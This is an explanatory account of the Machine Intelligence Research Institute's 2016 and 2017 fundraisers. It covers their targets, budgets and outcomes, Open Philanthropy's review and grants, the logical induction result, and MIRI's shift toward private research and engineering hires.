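# MIRI's 2016 and 2017 fundraisers: targets, plans and outcomes

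## MIRI's work and finances before the 2016 drive

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2016 and 2017 its staff worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that very capable AI systems act in the interests of the people who build and use them. MIRI relied on gifts and grants, and in each of those two years it held one drive, a public fundraiser with fixed dates, stated targets and a running total.

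MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that examined MIRI closely in 2016, the staff spent several years mainly explaining the dangers of advanced AI. They wrote for the public, sought out influential thinkers and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute took its present name and made technical research its main business. Nate Soares, a former Google employee who had been a MIRI researcher for about a year, became executive director in June 2015.

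MIRI grew from three full-time researchers to six during 2015. Its September 2016 fundraiser page listed seven technical research staff, two more researchers who had agreed to join, and six associates and interns (MIRI 2016). Soares left himself out of the count because his job was mostly administrative.

These people divided their time between two research agendas. The older one, agent foundations, dates from 2014 and concerns how an ideal reasoner should reason and make decisions. One of its central problems is logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Someone who cannot compute a very distant digit of π should presumably give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one in ten, but standard probability theory allows only zero or one.

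Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, announced the machine learning agenda in May 2016. It started from the possibility that techniques like those of present-day machine learning would lead to general AI (MIRI 2016). Taylor and two colleagues, half the research team, would work mostly on eight problems for at least a year. One problem was how to get a program to recognise cases its training left open, and ask about them. For example, if every training picture with a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every picture without one was taken in sunshine, the program should ask how to classify a tank in sunshine. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues 2016) grouped the eight problems under two obstacles: giving a system the right objective, and avoiding harm when the objective is slightly wrong.

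In MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, reported that the staff had expected modest progress on both logical uncertainty and error tolerance, but had made "sizable" progress on the first and little on the second. Error tolerance is the study of systems that remain safe and correctable when their designers have made mistakes. It then became one of the two main concerns of the machine learning agenda, so the new programme was partly an attempt to shift work to an area where the old one had made little progress.

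### How the drives worked

Until 2015, MIRI's summer fundraisers used matching, in which a large donor promises to give as much as other donors do, up to a cap. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, a July 2015 post, explains why the staff were dropping it. Most of their large donors were happy to give whether or not anyone else did, so a match was less of an incentive than it appeared. Matching also drew attention away from what MIRI would do with the money and toward the dealings between large and small donors.

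For the summer drive of 2015 Soares (2015) set out five targets instead, each tied to a level of growth.

| Target | What MIRI planned to do at that level |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continue all current work and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Grow to about ten core researchers and take on side projects |
| $1.5 million | Recruit top mathematicians worldwide and make more competitive job offers |
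| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, host conferences and begin to lengthen the runway |
| $6 million | Start at least one further research team with a different approach |

MIRI (2015) wrote on its page for the drive that donors would "collectively decide how quickly we develop as an organization".

MIRI meant to keep a twelve-month runway at each of the first three levels. Runway is the time an organisation could keep spending at its planned rate from reserves and committed income alone. Unlike a bank balance, it shrinks with each new salary even before any money is spent, because the planned rate rises. An institute with $2 million has twelve months of runway at $2 million a year, but only eight at $3 million. A drive target was therefore the additional money a team of a given size would need to cover a year's spending.

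### Income and spending in 2015

MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors in the summer drive, its largest yet, and passed the first two targets. A second drive followed in December. *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) reported a winter total of $351,298 from 175 donors; Bourgon's review later gave $328,148. Both figures are above the lowest winter target, $150,000, and below the next, $450,000. The summer result stood out against the averages for the previous five years, which were about $340,000 for summer drives and about $250,000 for winter drives.

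Revenue for the whole year was about $1.6 million. The two drives raised $960,000 of this. Another $467,000 came from off-fundraiser donations, which are gifts, other than institutional grants, made outside a drive. The remaining $167,000 was grant money from the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. Spending rose by nearly three quarters, from $950,000 in 2014 to $1.65 million, so MIRI roughly broke even in its best year of ordinary fundraising.

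Some of the income was also unreliable. Total contributions rose 28 percent in 2015, but the increase included a one-time gift of $219,000 from an anonymous funder, and Peter Thiel, the technology investor, stopped giving that year. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had given $526,316 in 2013 but $104,822 in 2014.

In January 2016, the staff estimated that a team of about ten full-time researchers would need close to $2 million a year by the middle of 2017, about $400,000 more than they had just raised. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) announced a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson, an entrepreneur and computational biologist, which helped meet this need. Soares wrote in the update that a single drive in September would replace the usual summer and winter ones. By then, a much larger possible funder had been studying MIRI for months.

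### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was then called the Open Philanthropy Project and was a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff had talked informally with MIRI for years, and those conversations had helped persuade them to take up AI risk as a cause. It was harder to decide whether MIRI's own research deserved funding, because the work didn't fit neatly into any academic field and few people had both the background and the independence to evaluate it.

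Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, led the investigation. MIRI sent him five papers or results from the previous eighteen months, all on agent foundations. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the area where MIRI thought it had done better than expected. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire might contribute.

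Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors, and two of them reviewed each of the four written works in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). No outside reviewer saw the fifth item, logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed a presentation of it instead. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it related to safety. The staff and advisors then met for a full day to compare their impressions.

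They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. They also tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research they might support. Some advisors thought that versions of the research could have significant value if pursued well, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. But there was strong agreement that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning.

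Open Philanthropy compared the scale of the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would do substantially more. That is a harsh comparison for an institute spending over $1.6 million a year, though it covers only the reviewed items. Soares had also proposed a paper on a long-standing problem in game theory, which he expected to impress outsiders more than any of the four written works, but it was not in the final set.

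The individual reviews vary a good deal. Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Reviewers were most critical of a paper on learning from results that arrive after unlimited delays. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert could do so in a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the proofs. A paper on how a computer proof system can reason about its own proofs fared far better. Its outside reviewer guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. An advisor who considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew still rated it less promising than usual as safety research, so the objection to this paper was to the choice of problem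 and had little to do with skill.

### MIRI's reply

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant that followed, it called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms mostly reasonable. Soares (2016) went through them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He conceded that neither of the two reviewed papers on logical uncertainty was particularly compelling alone. One gave a way to respect known logical relations between claims and the other a way to learn from observed patterns, but the simplest methods for doing each turned out to conflict. Working on that conflict had led MIRI to logical induction, which he considered a much more interesting result, but the outside reviewers had no chance to assess it.

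He answered some objections by restating the aim. One objection was that an algorithm would take absurdly long to run. He replied that existing theories of ideal induction could not be computed at all, so a very slow method was progress. He thought he and the advisors had two deeper disagreements, which reviews of individual papers were unlikely to settle. He considered it much harder than they did to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

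MIRI's staff had also predicted this reception before the reviews began. They told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, argued in an email that the techniques useful for safe AI would have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves.

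If that is right, an unimpressed reviewer is weak evidence against the research, though not evidence in its favour. An institute with poor results would have had the same reason to give this warning. Soares did commit to something more testable by giving percentages for how outside reviewers would rate each written work.

| Work | Forecast: bad / "meh" / good | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting logical relations (*Inductive Coherence*) | 20 / 60 / 20 | Clear and apparently correct, but of doubtful importance |
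| Learning with unbounded delays | 35 / 57 / 8 | Negative, with gaps in the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft | 40 / 35 / 25 | Very mixed |
| Proof system reasoning about itself | 25 / 65 / 10 | Favourable |

He was about right on the first three, but he had given the actual verdict on the last only a one-in-ten chance. He had also written that serious technical flaws would surprise him. After the review of the delays paper, he admitted that its proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. On the whole, the forecasts show that MIRI knew how its work looked to outsiders, though they cannot show whether the outsiders were mistaken.

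### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to close much of MIRI's funding gap and pay for four to six more full-time researchers. It declined mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations. It was also concerned that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and very little hands-on experience of machine learning, and it thought MIRI's way of communicating had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

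Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. The staff doubted their own assessment of the research, and if they had underrated it, few conventional funders were likely to fund it. They thought MIRI brought new technical people into the field without drawing many away from more valuable work. The machine learning agenda might also turn out better than the old one, though there was still almost nothing to review. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that this deserved some support. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review.

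None of this determined a particular sum, and Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. It chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude, which was close to what it expected to offer stronger academic grantees in the field. It saw a strong chance of renewal after a year, but warned that funding beyond two or three years would probably depend on a stronger case for the research. It renewed its support in 2017.

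The $500,000 grant helped MIRI's finances but did not transform them. During the investigation, MIRI held $2.4 to $2.6 million in reserve and was spending about $2 million a year, so its reserves would last 14 to 16 months. At that rate, the grant covered another three months. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending additional time on fundraising only if MIRI had a budget of $3 to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. When MIRI announced the grant in September 2016, it said that its growth plans still assumed other donors would give as they had in 2015.

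## The autumn 2016 drive and its shortfall

From 16 September to 31 October 2016, MIRI held a single drive as a trial replacement for its usual summer and winter drives. The staff wanted to spend less of the year raising money and imagined holding one drive each year from then on. They asked people who normally gave in December to pledge early, and counted pledges and employers' matching gifts towards the total.

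MIRI expected to spend about $1.75 million in 2016 and $2 to $2.2 million in 2017. Its reserves of about $2.4 million would last about 14 months at the 2017 rate. In the longer term, it aimed for a technical staff of 13 to 17, up from seven, and an annual budget of $3 to $4 million. If it reached that size with two years' runway, it would probably stop trying to grow. Two years' runway at that budget would require $6 to $8 million in reserves, roughly three times what it had.

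| Target | What MIRI expected to be able to do |
|---|---|
| $750,000 (basic) | Carry out its growth plans, with some caution |
| $1 million (growth) | Make riskier hiring decisions, and perhaps fall below a year's runway |
| $1.25 million (stretch) | Grow faster than planned with no real risk of falling below a year's runway |

At the two higher levels, MIRI also hoped to pay more outside researchers for early work on logical induction and the machine learning agenda, and to spend more time on outreach and on trying out possible recruits. Money beyond $1.25 million would hardly change its plans for 2017.

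Meeting the basic target would not have covered MIRI's 2017 budget. MIRI expected four fifths of the coming year's donations to come from the drive and the rest from off-fundraiser donations. It also expected a final $80,000 from the Future of Life Institute and thought Open Philanthropy would probably renew its $500,000 grant. On those assumptions, raising $750,000 in the drive meant a total income of about $1.5 million, and raising $1 million meant about $1.8 million. Only the top target, which meant a total income of about $2.1 million, would cover the budget without using reserves. The four-fifths share was also optimistic, since the two 2015 drives had together brought in about two thirds of non-grant donations.

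MIRI (2016) also posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Soares wrote there that he felt reasonably good about reaching the first target, but it wasn't a sure thing. A few regular donors were giving less than usual, so MIRI would probably need new ones.

### Logical induction

The drive opened four days after MIRI announced logical induction in the post *New paper* (2016). Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers had not seen this result, so it was the main new evidence MIRI could offer donors.

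*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a claim a probability of 50 percent on some day, anyone may buy or sell its share that day for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one at a time, settling which shares pay out.

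Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every large n. A trader can profit without knowing any of the digits. It sells one share for each digit, collects 50 cents every time and pays out $1 on about one share in ten. It gains about 40 cents a share on average, and its profit keeps growing for as long as it trades. At a price of 10 cents this strategy earns nothing, and a trader can make money only by finding a quick way to predict the digits.

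Or suppose a program will output a single number, and the reasoner prices "the output is 0" at 70 cents and "the output is 1" at 60 cents. A trader who sells the reasoner one share of each collects $1.30 and owes at most $1, because at most one of the statements can be true. If the reasoner kept mispricing such pairs, it would keep losing money.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter follow-up paper, defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses do not. "Efficiently computable" means the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

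The π example concerns a statistical pattern, and the program example concerns a known logical relation. Each of MIRI's earlier methods had handled only one of these, but a logical inductor has to learn both. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that satisfies the definition, and they proved that the definition implies many other desirable properties. For example, a logical inductor comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

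The paper describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Some of the first public discussion came from people close to MIRI. Yuan (2016), who had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013 and had occasionally tutored its staff, explained the idea on a mathematics blog in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*.

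When MIRI (2016) answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 October, Soares described the result as serious progress on two, perhaps three, of five large problems he had named a year earlier. He said it had made him more confident in MIRI's methods, and that he would have lost confidence in them after five years without results of this calibre. But he also called it "only one step" and said it was not itself a tool for aligning AI systems.

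### How MIRI rated its progress

MIRI forecasts its progress in each research area and later rates the progress it made. During the drive, donors had only the ratings for 2015. The 2016 ratings appeared in MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), and a month later *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) put them on a scale of 1 (limited progress), 2 (weak to modest), 3 (modest), 4 (modest to strong) and 5 (sizable). A score depends on the largest technical result in an area, regardless of how many smaller ones there were. Scores aren't additive, so three 1s don't equal one 3.

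| Area | Forecast for 2016 | Rating for 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and how an agent can learn about a world it is part of | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about a smarter one, such as its future self) | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification (giving a system the right objective) | 3 | 2 |

MIRI had seen no major advance in Vingean reflection since late 2012 and had planned to give the area less attention, so it was a large surprise when a new method, logical induction, solved several of the area's outstanding problems.

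MIRI had planned to work more on error tolerance and value specification, the main concerns of its machine learning agenda, but made less progress than it forecast in both. It had also fallen short on error tolerance in 2015. MIRI blamed the early stage of the work and the time researchers had spent writing up results and proposals. Almost all the year's success was therefore in agent foundations, the agenda that Open Philanthropy thought had limited potential to reduce risk. MIRI's staff rated how far the research advanced, not whether it was worth doing, so their score of 5 doesn't settle that disagreement.

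### Questions during the drive

In the October question session, one reader asked what would convince the staff that MIRI was not worth donating to. Soares said he could be convinced by learning that universities and companies would do the neglected research anyway, or that MIRI's approach was doomed and its staff could not usefully turn to something else. An ordinary donor would have trouble checking either. Another reader asked how someone with college-level mathematics should judge the work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that he knew of no substitute for weighing a lot of indirect evidence. He listed some that counted against MIRI, including that leading decision theorists had not publicly endorsed its decision theory work in any significant way.

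Readers also asked about hiring and mistakes. Two researchers had already signed on, and Malo Bourgon hoped the next couple of hires after them would be for the machine learning agenda. Soares thought MIRI's biggest mistake of the year was probably the time it had spent on write-ups, including the logical induction paper. He also thought he had explained MIRI's reasoning badly to Open Philanthropy.

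A sceptic challenged Soares on this last point in the comments on the forum version of the appeal. Daniel Dewey had worked with MIRI before and studied its agenda at length, but was still not convinced. The sceptic thought weak research was a better explanation than poor communication, and wrote that MIRI's account made it sound "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares replied that he had let the discussion focus on which specific failure each piece of research would prevent, although MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. This plausibly explains why the review was wasted, but it gave donors no new reason to think the research was good. The sceptic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. He later conceded the bet and said the money would go to MIRI.

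### The result and the outside case for MIRI

With four days left, the drive had raised about $384,000. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), published on 11 November, gave a total of $589,316 from 247 donors, nearly half of it from the last week. The count in December was $589,248 from 251 donors, and the annual review later gave $595,947. On any of these figures, the drive was MIRI's second-largest but fell about $160,000 short of its lowest target.

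MIRI wanted to hire several candidates for three-month trials but could not afford to try them all. It estimated that each extra $75,000 a year would pay for one more trial over the next 18 months, up to a limit of three to five. By that estimate, closing the gap would pay for about two more trials. MIRI asked donors to close it by the end of the year, and several outsiders argued that they should.

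Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made the fullest case for donating, and Bensinger (2016) pointed donors to it in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*. Cotton-Barratt had never given to MIRI before and did not fully endorse its work. He was not convinced that its agenda, or any other, was what AI safety needed, so he favoured supporting several. He thought the fast-growing work closer to mainstream machine learning was short of talented people more than money. MIRI had people it could hire and had just missed its target, so he thought an extra dollar would probably do more there. He guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20, though he was very unsure of the number.

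He also considered Open Philanthropy's comparison with an unsupervised graduate student unfair, because in a new field much of the difficulty lies in stating a problem precisely, and the solution may be easy once someone has done that. But he said some of MIRI's writing had been unclear, and he was giving now partly because it had begun to explain itself better. MIRI, by contrast, thought it had spent too long on write-ups and planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.

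Two of the people behind Open Philanthropy's critical review also suggested MIRI to individual donors. In Open Philanthropy's year-end list, Dewey called it a "reasonably strong option", while repeating the strong reservations about its past research. He knew of no other organisation so fully focused on global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Nick Beckstead made MIRI his first choice for that cause because he saw a larger funding gap there than at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he had once worked. Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst and former MIRI intern, was more impressed by the research and singled out logical induction. He split his donation between the two institutes, giving somewhat more to MIRI. For Cotton-Barratt and Beckstead, though, the shortfall was a large part of the case for giving to MIRI.

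### Waiting donors or declining support

In November, MIRI offered two possible explanations for the shortfall. Many donors might be waiting until the end of the year, as they had in years with a winter drive, or support might be falling significantly. The staff leaned towards the first explanation, based on what they called weak preliminary evidence from their donor records. They said that if the money came in by the end of the year, they could expect steady support and use new donations to hire fairly quickly. Otherwise, they would have to build a longer runway before adding many people.

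Bensinger reported in December that MIRI was halfway to closing the gap, and by 22 December donors had closed it. Revenue was $1.73 million on 11 November, including the $500,000 grant, and reached $2.29 million by the end of the year. MIRI therefore received about $560,000 in the last seven weeks, three and a half times the gap. It received about $430,000 in December alone, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when it was running winter drives.

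This strongly favours the first explanation. MIRI's breakdown of its donors by date also suggested that existing supporters had waited to give, and that no wave of new donors had arrived at the end. People who gave in 2015 gave 89 percent as much in 2016, compared with an average of about 46 percent for American charities. Only 45 percent of the 2015 donors gave again, so the result depended on larger donors or on people who had increased their gifts.

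The second explanation is harder to dismiss for MIRI's ordinary supporters, because two large sums account for most of the year's growth. Without the Open Philanthropy grant, 2016 revenue was about $1.79 million, 13 percent above 2015. Without Blake Borgeson's $300,000 as well, it was about $1.49 million, 6 percent below 2015. But 2015 revenue included a one-time gift of $219,000, and with that also removed, 2016 was about 9 percent higher. Ordinary support was therefore probably growing slowly, and certainly did not collapse.

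Soares had worried in October that donors were holding back because they expected Open Philanthropy to pay for MIRI, or because they read its grant as a signal to give less. He had projected $1.6 to $2 million for 2016 without the grant. The actual $1.79 million was near the middle of that range, so there is little sign that the grant displaced other money over the full year.

Some of the late money fits neither explanation. Bayesian Investor's *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), a blog post from the day MIRI announced that it had closed the gap, argued that donations from the usual sources had stagnated because AI safety was becoming respectable. On this view, people had given partly out of loyalty to a small group at odds with the mainstream, and that division was now fading. The blogger, who had last donated in 2009, gave again partly because this pattern seemed to reward the wrong behaviour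 in charities. Like Cotton-Barratt, he had not been waiting for December. Both gave at least partly because other people had not, and they might never have given to a drive that reached its target in October.

The late appeal also makes it harder to judge the trial of holding one drive a year. MIRI was not officially running a winter drive, but it published a progress bar for the missing $160,000 and directed readers to the endorsements, so its strong December does not show how much donors would give without an appeal. The trial also failed to save staff time, which was its purpose. In April 2017, MIRI wrote that there was a good chance it would return to two drives that year.

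## New funders, new plans and the targets for December 2017

When 2017 began, MIRI had only just made up the shortfall from its autumn 2016 fundraiser. By December it had received $1.01 million from one cryptocurrency investor and $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, and it was asking donors to fund a much faster expansion into research that it was keeping partly private.

### Shorter timelines and private research

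In its April strategy update, MIRI reported that its senior staff now thought general AI was more likely to arrive soon. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory openly aimed at general AI. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, had also gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest, with no great conceptual advance. The staff inferred that matching people in other fields might take fewer new ideas than MIRI had assumed.

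The change was moderate. The researchers disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built general AI by 2035. But if general AI did come early, the groups already in the field would probably build it, using something like present-day machine learning. MIRI therefore wanted closer ties with OpenAI and DeepMind, and already had a joint research project with DeepMind. Soares passed much of the management to Bourgon so that he could do more research himself.

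This new view made one of Open Philanthropy's 2016 objections more pressing, which was that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if advanced AI came soon through deep learning.

MIRI responded by exploring some new directions, and it planned to keep that work private until at least late 2017. The staff feared that some results would help others build general AI sooner, leaving less time for alignment research. Privacy would also spare researchers from weighing this risk each time they found something. MIRI meant to reconsider in the autumn, but its *2017 in review* (2018) describes a growing policy, in place since early 2017, of withholding many results.

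For the new work, MIRI also began looking for software engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, and its summer trials led to one hire. MIRI later explained that agent foundations had required researchers whose sense of what was worth pursuing closely matched its own. The new projects had clearer next steps, so more people could contribute.

Soares expected fewer new public results than in the previous two years. On MIRI's five-point scale, he forecast a 3 for decision theory, a 2 for logical uncertainty and world-modelling, and a 1 each for Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification. MIRI later rated the first two as he had forecast. It gave a 4 to "robust delegation", a new category that covered Vingean reflection, so he had underestimated progress there for the second year in a row. It published no separate ratings for error tolerance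 and value specification.

### The Ethereum gift and a changed team

On 30 May, an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave MIRI $1.01 million. MIRI's staff wrote in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) that they had not expected it. It was the largest single contribution MIRI had received, about 70 percent more than the whole 2016 drive had raised. MIRI did not return to two drives a year after all, and held only one, in December. The same investor gave about $15.6 million more in 2021, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021).

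MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined as full-time researchers, and that Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left. Taylor had launched the machine learning agenda fourteen months earlier, and LaVictoire had also worked on it. They left on good terms, but the agenda shrank with their departure. MIRI still considered the agenda's problems highly important, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

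This fits poorly with MIRI's account of the year, because the agenda that shrank was the one aimed at AI resembling present-day systems, which MIRI now thought more likely to matter. The private projects may have been a better response to the same concern, but donors could not compare them with that agenda.

The departures also left MIRI under budget. In April it planned to spend $2.1 to $2.5 million in 2017, but by December it expected to spend about $1.9 million. It ultimately spent just under $2.1 million.

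### The three-year grant

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI received the first $1.25 million that month, according to its *Fundraising success* (2018). Each year's payment was two and a half times the 2016 grant.

In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy attributed the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom both the field generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered outstanding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with similar qualifications and similar enthusiasm for MIRI's technical work. The new review was also the first outside assessment of logical induction that Open Philanthropy reported.

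Even so, the balance of its advisors' opinions left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. It now had more confidence in a weaker claim, that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" given how different it was from other safety research. A funder can hold both views, since a small chance of a very large benefit may be worth paying for. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally offer another laboratory a comparable grant based on one such review. In MIRI's case, the review added to earlier reasons for support, such as MIRI's long history of work on the problem.

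Earlier in 2017, Daniel Dewey had estimated a 10 percent chance that agent foundations research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to find or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which would leave less for agent foundations to contribute. But few others would do this research if MIRI did not, and he trusted its staff's judgement, so he was still keen to support some of it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

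Soares answered that basic theory often helps people see which tools fit a problem, as probability theory has done for machine learning. He also thought that seemingly small early design choices could cause trouble for decades. His example was the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That choice dates from the early 1970s and still causes security flaws. The example supports his point about early mistakes but doesn't show that MIRI's kind of theory would catch them.

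The grant paid for growth, but mostly in work other than the piece of mathematics that had persuaded Open Philanthropy. MIRI had finished that mathematics in 2016, and its main plan was to hire engineers for newer and partly private projects. The favourable review was therefore good evidence of the team's ability but much weaker evidence of what the new money would produce.

Open Philanthropy also worried less than in 2016 that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had since funded more work in the field. Holden Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* puts Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants on AI risk at about $40 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI. MIRI's $3.75 million grant was modest by comparison, although it was more than half of the $6.5 million awarded in three technical safety grants.

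### Half the budget

Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* describes $1.25 million as half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, because relying so heavily on one funder makes an organisation fragile.

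Open Philanthropy's grant was a fixed amount, although an ordinary donor could have mistaken it for a dollar-for-dollar match. Open Philanthropy had said only that it was open to giving more if MIRI could usefully spend more than its conservative estimate, if the extra spending seemed valuable enough, and if other donors kept Open Philanthropy's share at or below half. A gift in December might make a later increase possible, but would not automatically lead to one.

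MIRI was already planning to spend more than the estimate. At the budgets it announced in December, $1.25 million a year would cover about 45 percent of spending in 2018 and 36 percent in 2019. Other sources would have to supply about $1.55 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2019. In 2016, MIRI's revenue apart from the Open Philanthropy grant had been $1.79 million.

### The December targets

In the appeal that opened the fundraiser, MIRI (2017) said it aimed to hire about ten new research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. It had just hired the first two: Jesse Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, who had been lead architect at Quixey, a search start-up. If hiring went to plan, MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

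This replaced the 2016 plan to stop growing at 13 to 17 researchers. MIRI now expected to grow past that size, and thought that for the near future each additional researcher would be about as useful as the last.

| Target | What MIRI expected to be able to do |
|---|---|
| $625,000 (basic) | Hire as planned in 2018, but probably slow or stop growing in 2019 |
| $850,000 (mainline growth) | Carry out the full two-year plan and roughly double the research staff |
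| $1.25 million (rapid growth) | Add people about twice as quickly, or pay new researchers more |

If MIRI's income rose tenfold, it would spend more on recruitment and paid trial periods. It would probably use any money it couldn't spend on faster hiring to start separate projects that reduce the risk from AI in other ways.

MIRI did not publish the calculation behind the targets, but it gave enough figures to reconstruct the middle one. It expected its reserves and the next $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy to leave it with about 9 months' runway at the start of 2019, and it wanted 18. At $3.5 million a year, the other 9 months would cost about $2.6 million. MIRI assumed that a third of its donations up to the start of 2019 would come from this drive, a third from the next drive and a third from donations outside the fundraisers. A third of $2.6 million is about $875,000, close to the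 target of $850,000.

On the same assumptions, the basic target would give MIRI 18 months' runway at a budget of about $3 million a year, which explains why growth would have to slow in 2019. The top target would support about $4.25 million a year, enough to grow roughly one and a half times as fast as planned, so "about twice as quickly" looks optimistic.

In this reconstruction, about two thirds of the $850,000 middle target was for a longer runway. MIRI had aimed for 12 months in earlier drives, but now thought 18 more appropriate because it was larger. Under the old rule, the missing 3 months would have cost about $875,000, and this drive's share would have been about $290,000. A longer runway makes it easier to offer people permanent jobs, but a donor who gave $850,000 would have been paying for additional security as well as new researchers.

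### From a good future back to MIRI's research

In the appeal, MIRI also explained how it thought its work could affect the long-term future, reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. It wanted humanity to eventually work out what the best future is, without anyone rushing to lock in a flawed version. This would require a stable period in which people could improve their judgement, which could begin only once the immediate danger from general AI had passed. Some new technology would have to end that danger, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get one in time was to use early general AI for a few science and engineering tasks. The system should be aligned and have only the capabilities those tasks required, because each additional capability would make alignment harder. Its developers would need tight security, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead over their rivals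 to spend time on safety. They would also have to understand which problems each part of the system was solving. MIRI expected that most kinds of AI could not be aligned after the fact without years of delay, so leading researchers would have to choose designs that people could understand and align from the start. MIRI was trying to help them do this by looking for gaps in existing theories of reasoning and decision-making.

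The argument gives MIRI a clear role, but many other things have to go right for its research to matter. MIRI described this as the most likely of several routes to success, though it believed that no existing project met the conditions. It planned to share its insights with leading developers, so its private research could also have been useful. Donors were in a worse position, because MIRI had promised to explain several of the steps in the near future and a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum later reported finding no such explanation.

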